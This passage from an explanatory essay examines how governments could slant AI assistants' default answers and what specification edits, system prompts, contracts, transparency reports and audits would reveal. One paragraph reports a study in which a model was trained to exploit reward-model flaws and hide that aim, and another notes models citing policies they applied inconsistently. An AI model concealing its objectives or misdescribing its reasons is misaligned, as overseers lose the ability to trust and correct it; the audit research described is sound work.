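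These studies show that a film can change some opinions, but they do not measure the added effect of script approval. To measure that, researchers would have to show one audience the film the Pentagon approved and another the film its makers first planned, which usually was never made. Shu and colleagues could make the equivalent comparison for AI by having a model write two versions of the same history.

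### Small effects on many people

An average effect too small to notice in any one person can still matter if it pushes a large number of people in the same direction. Suppose 100 million people vote in an election, 10% of them ask an assistant about an issue that affects their choice, and a slant in its answers changes the votes of 1% of those who ask:

100,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 100,000 votes

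The 1% is an assumption, set below the two-to-three-point gaps that models produced in the US election trial when told to persuade. If 40% of the effect lasts until election day, as it did after a month in the British trials, 40,000 votes remain. If competing sources cancel half of those, 20,000 remain, or 0.02% of the total. That would not change the outcome of most elections. But George W. Bush won Florida in the 2000 presidential election by 537 votes out of nearly six million, and 0.02% of the votes cast there would have been about 1,200.

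Repeated exposure could increase the effect. The trials mostly measured one or two encounters, whereas more than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, and some will return to the same subject many times. Daniel Karell, senior author on the history study, says in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* that its modest effects "could compound" for frequent users, though the experiment did not test this. Research on television partly supports this idea. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that the introduction of Fox News in 1996 persuaded between 3% and 8% of its viewers to vote Republican. Those viewers had watched for months or years, and none of the AI trials here has tested exposure that long.

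Other sources of information can also make the effect much smaller than the estimate. Voters hear from relatives, newspapers and candidates, and many hold views that one answer won't change. They can also switch assistants, but this protects them only if they notice the slant and the alternatives don't share it. Where the government controls both the news and the assistants, people have fewer sources to correct a slanted answer. But they have probably heard the official account many times already, so the assistant may change fewer minds than it would among people hearing that account for the first time.

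## What would disclosure reveal, and what would it miss?

Tests can show that an assistant's default answer has changed, but tracing the change to a government requires records from the developer, the government or both. The table below matches seven kinds of record to the influence each could reveal.

| Record | What it could reveal | Can the public see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour specification with dated changes | A new rule about which questions are contested | OpenAI and Anthropic publish theirs |
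| System prompt | An instruction added to a finished model | Anthropic and xAI published theirs as of November 2025 |
| Training-data summary | Large sources of state text | EU law requires one |
| Government contract and correspondence | Purchasing terms, complaints and threats | Partly, through records requests |
| Report of government requests | Orders and, if the company counts them, informal requests | For user data and search results, but not for what ChatGPT or Claude says |
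| Government test questions and results | What officials treat as slant | Not for models that US agencies buy |
| Side-by-side access to public and government versions | A separate version for officials | Only the public version |

### An answer that changes after a contract

Suppose a developer signs a contract with a federal agency on 1 March, and by early April its public assistant has changed its answer to the question "Does unconscious bias affect hiring?" The answer used to open with studies that found an effect, and now it opens by saying that researchers dispute the concept. The 2025 executive order on "woke AI" lists unconscious bias among the ideas the administration objects to, so the contract is an obvious possible cause.

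Suppose also that a researcher collected 100 answers in February and 100 more in April under the same conditions, and that the share opening with the supportive studies fell from 80% to 30%. That drop is far larger than random variation would explain, but the developer may have released a new model in March or changed its policy on every contested subject.

The behaviour specification is the easiest record to check. If the developer added a line in mid-March that made unconscious bias an open question, the edit would confirm that the company wanted the change, but not who had asked for it. If the edit dated from the previous December, the signed contract would be a less likely cause, though the company might have acted during the negotiations or in response to the order. An edit may also predate the change in behaviour, since OpenAI, for one, writes its specification up to three months ahead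 of the behaviour it describes. If no line changed, the researcher could rule out very little, because the company could have given its raters new instructions or changed the weight of one reward score without editing the public document.

Researchers can use published system prompts to test whether a prompt change altered a model's answer. They can ask the same model the question 100 times with the February prompt and 100 times with the April one. If the February prompt brings back the old answer, the April prompt caused the change. If both produce the new answer, the cause lies elsewhere, probably in training. This test works only if the published prompt is complete, and xAI's was incomplete in July 2025.

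A training-data summary would reveal almost nothing new about the case, because it lists sources of data, and a developer can reverse an assistant's answer without adding or dropping a source.

The contract would show whether the purchase gave the agency any say over the assistant's answers. A clause like the Energy Department's, which requires neutral default responses, would show that the government had asked for neutrality in general, but not whether anyone had mentioned unconscious bias. If there were no such clause, that contract would impose no such duty in writing, but the government could still have made a request some other way.

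Correspondence could be much better evidence. An email of 10 March from an official complaining about this answer, with a reply promising a fix, would nearly settle the matter. The researcher could request the agency's emails under the Freedom of Information Act, as Secker and Alford requested the Pentagon's film database. But the agency can withhold confidential commercial information, and the law does not cover messages that stay inside the company. Agencies also hold the documents that vendors supply under the budget office's memo on the Unbiased AI Principles. The memo does not require their publication, and Vought advised agencies to avoid, where practicable, making vendors disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights.

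The government's own tests could have given the developer a motive for the change. According to NIST, the federal standards agency that houses CAISI, CAISI has an agreement with the GSA to help evaluate models at the purchasing stage. If officials asked the model about unconscious bias in February, marked its answer as slanted, and then passed the April version, the developer would have had a clear reason to make the change. If the tests included nothing on race or hiring, the contract would be a less likely explanation, although a cautious developer might have guessed what officials would dislike.

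Side-by-side access would show whether the federal version had changed too. If both versions changed on the same day, they probably share a model or a prompt, and either agency pressure or an ordinary update could explain the change. If the federal version still gave the February answer, the contract would seem a less likely cause, unless the agency was running an older model it had approved. The researcher would therefore need version numbers as well as answers.

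The most convincing evidence would combine a dated complaint, a dated internal change that the company made in response, and a test showing that this change produced the new answer. At present, an outsider might obtain the complaint and could sometimes run the test, but would seldom see the internal change.

### What companies publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose, using 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14, while a middle group of seven, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, averaged 36. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models and the effects of that use.

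Part of the fall may come from changes in method. The researchers rewrote many of the indicators and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. They also had to collect the information on six companies themselves, whereas in 2024 every company scored had submitted a report. But scores also fell for companies they had scored before, including Meta (by 29 points) and OpenAI (by 14). Stanford University (2025) notes that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and that Google was so late with its documents on Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned it.

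Several indicators are relevant to government influence. They cover the default system prompt, the behaviours a developer permits and prohibits, a log of changes to the model, policy differences between regions, the five largest government contracts, and commitments to governments. None covers government requests to change answers, so a company could score 100 without disclosing the email in the hiring case.

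The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the required form as a "common minimal baseline". Developers must list the websites that supplied the most data, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. For large companies, this means the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. A company that fails to publish a summary risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Revera's *EU Introduces Mandatory Template for the Public Summary for AI models*.

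Officials designed the summary mainly for other purposes. The European Commission's *General FAQ* names copyright holders as the example of people it should help, and *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) adds data protection. The European AI Office's slides, *Template for summary of training data* (2025), quote the Act's guidance that the summary should be comprehensive in scope "rather than technically detailed". A publisher can use a list of websites to find out whether a developer copied its work, but a researcher who wants to know why an answer favours Beijing needs to know what the pages said, how often the model processed them and how the developer filtered them.

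The list could still help detect information supply. The main English site of Russia's Pravda network, for example, has so many pages in Common Crawl that it might well appear among a developer's largest sources. Its presence would confirm that the developer had collected the text, but not that the text had changed any answers. The list would also miss most copied propaganda, because most of the Chinese state text that Waight and colleagues found was on sites whose names give no sign that they carry it.

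Summaries of modified models may be more informative. Revera reports that a company that modifies another company's model has to summarize only the data it added. A business that retrained a Chinese model on a ministry's publications would have to list those publications separately, so they would not be lost among billions of ordinary web pages.

### Reports of government requests

Technology companies have published counts of government requests for years, but the counts that cover AI assistants mostly concern users' data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 requests for information other than content, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests between January and June 2026. Anthropic also reports on government requests for data. Neither company has a category for demands to change what its assistant says.

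The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms and search engines, comes closer because it requires companies to report orders to act against illegal content. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, which covers ChatGPT, reports no such orders in 2025, and OpenAI also reported none for February to December 2024. These figures count only legally binding orders from authorities in EU member states, so they exclude a US contract, a minister's phone call and a letter like the one Missouri's attorney general sent over ChatGPT's ranking of presidents. In the hiring case, a report of zero orders would be accurate even if an American official had dictated the new answer.

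The law's reporting forms also fit chatbots poorly. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude.ai, and the company says the official templates are "not always suitable" for such a service.

Search companies report more. According to Microsoft's *Government Requests for Content Removal Report*, governments made 3,170 removal requests in the second half of 2025, and the company acted on 2,960, including 351 of China's 384. Such removals could affect an assistant that relies on the same search index, because it can't cite a page that the index no longer contains. But Microsoft combines the figures for Bing, OneDrive and other services and does not list its Copilot assistant separately. The totals are also a poor measure of political censorship, because South Korea made 2,249 of the requests, and Microsoft attributes the rise in Korean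 requests to sexual images shared without consent.

Google counts removal requests every six months. According to Maynard's *Government Requests to Remove Content from Google*, the data cover 42 products and 22 reasons for removal, including criticism of the government, and record what Google did about each item. It is not clear whether Gemini is one of the 42 products.

Developers of AI assistants would find it harder to match that level of detail. A removed video has an address, a date and a government that requested its removal, whereas a default narrative consists of many differently worded answers, and one change in training can alter thousands of them. A developer could instead count the requests and record who made each one, what it concerned, whether the company refused and, if it didn't, which part of the system it changed.

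Companies sometimes disclose an individual demand when they object to it. *The Mythos Recall and the Global AI Sovereignty Debate* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in June 2026 that the US Commerce Department had ordered it to suspend foreign access to two of its models. The formal order concerned access rather than answers, and it would have been hard to hide from the customers who lost access. A quiet agreement to soften an answer would be easier to hide, because it would involve no formal order and no customers would lose access.

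### What auditors could find

A model may not behave as its published rules describe. Results from reward models trained only on factual statements also suggest that training can change an answer even when nobody wrote an instruction about it. Asking the assistant about its motives does not help either, because models in the Oversight Board's tests cited policies that they did not apply consistently. The Board could examine only the models' outputs, so it could not determine what caused the refusals.

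An auditor with access to the developer's systems could do much more. In the hiring case, the auditor could ask the same question of copies of the model saved after each stage of training to find where the answer changed. The auditor could also score the February and April answers with the old and new reward models. Suppose the February answer scored one point higher than the April answer under the old model and one point lower under the new one. Under the usual formula, the predicted share of raters preferring the February answer would have dropped from 73% to 27%. This would show that the reward model had come to favour the April answer, and the auditor could then read the raters' instructions and ask who approved them.

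Research on hidden objectives suggests that access to a model's parameters and training data helps investigators find them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers led by Anthropic trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it did not belong. The model also learned to conceal this aim. Four teams that did not know the aim then investigated the model. The three that could examine its parameters and training data found the aim, while the fourth, which could only put questions to the model, did not.

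Political slant might be easier or harder to find. A slant on one named question is easy to detect if the auditor thinks to ask about it, but a slight change of emphasis on a few subjects leaves fewer traces than a habit the model shows in many settings. The teams in the experiment also knew they were looking for something wrong. Even a complete technical audit would identify only the mechanism. If an official asked for the slant in conversation and a manager passed the request on as a preference for "more balance", the training records would contain only the manager's instruction.

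Outside auditors and researchers will soon have more access to ChatGPT in Europe. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission made it the first chatbot in the strictest tier of the EU's Digital Services Act (Schumacher 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). From January 2027 OpenAI must assess risks to elections and civic debate, submit to independent audits and give approved researchers data for studying those risks (Vermeulen and Lemoine 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). The non-profit AlgorithmWatch already uses the same right to data to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

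The designation covers ChatGPT as a search engine because it has 159.1 million search users in the EU. It is not settled whether the designation also covers answers that ChatGPT writes without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function may count as a related system whose risks OpenAI must assess. If regulators disagree, researchers may be able to study how ChatGPT chooses and cites its sources, but not how training changed an answer about unconscious bias.

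### Objections to disclosure

Developers compete on how they train models, so they have good reason to keep data mixtures and reward scores private. But much of what would help in the hiring case is not technical, and nobody could build a better model from the date of an official's complaint and the company's reply. IBM's score of 95 suggests that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. However, IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and Wan and colleagues found that such companies disclose considerably more than those that serve consumers.

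Security is a better reason for withholding some details. A published list of forbidden terms would help people get round an output filter, and a full account of a model's defences could help attackers. A developer could publish the subjects its filter covers and keep the terms private. Officials could publish test questions after they stop using them, so that researchers could check what the test contained.

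Officials can also use whatever a company publishes against it. *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech*, an article from the US free speech group FIRE, quotes a letter in which Missouri's attorney general accused OpenAI of bias, partly by appealing to "objective facts". A published rule on how to discuss presidents would have given the attorney general another text to attack. This risk falls mostly on the companies that disclose most. But secrecy did not protect the four companies that received the attorney general's letters, which demanded their internal records. A dated specification could even help a company under attack by proving that it adopted a rule before any official complained.

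Confidential access for auditors avoids many of these drawbacks, but it requires the public to trust the auditor instead of the company. An auditor paid by the company may want to be hired again, and one appointed by the government might have to investigate its own employer. The *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with AI companies and civil society groups, argues that private disclosure alone cannot create the trust that public transparency can. Auditors could answer part of this objection by publishing their methods and conclusions while keeping the underlying records private, but readers would still have to trust their account of those records.

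### Who proposes what

The Oversight Board has made the proposal that bears most directly on default narratives. It wants AI companies to disclose government requests that affect a model's output at any stage, from training to use after release, and to explain how they responded. Companies would also publish a policy on demands that conflict with human rights law. They would tell users when a legal restriction, company policy, formal request or informal pressure had influenced an answer, and would name the country and the restriction.

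After a recommendation from the Oversight Board, Meta began in 2024 to tell users when it had removed a post because of a government request. An assistant could do the same when a filter blocks an answer under a particular law. This would be much harder when the influence came through training, because the developer might not know which answers had changed. A public entry would then be more practical than a notice under each answer. It could record, for example, that an agency had complained about answers on unconscious bias and that the company had retrained the model in response.

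Other proposals would produce different evidence. The US budget office's list covers changes that vendors made for other governments but not for Washington, and only the purchasing agency receives the answers. The Oversight Board's proposal would cover every government and make the information public. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure in several of the weakest areas and think governments should consider requiring it. Such a requirement might produce better information on training data and government contracts, but a government that wanted to influence assistants' answers would have little reason to make companies report its own requests.

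Unlike the Oversight Board's recommendations to AI companies, the EU's rules carry penalties, so they could force a reluctant developer to open some of its records to auditors. The Board's proposal covers informal pressure, which the EU's count of binding orders omits, but it relies on the company to report requests that both it and the government may prefer to keep quiet. An auditor with a right to see training changes and the reasons for them could check the company's reports for omissions, but might miss a request that an official made by telephone to avoid leaving evidence.
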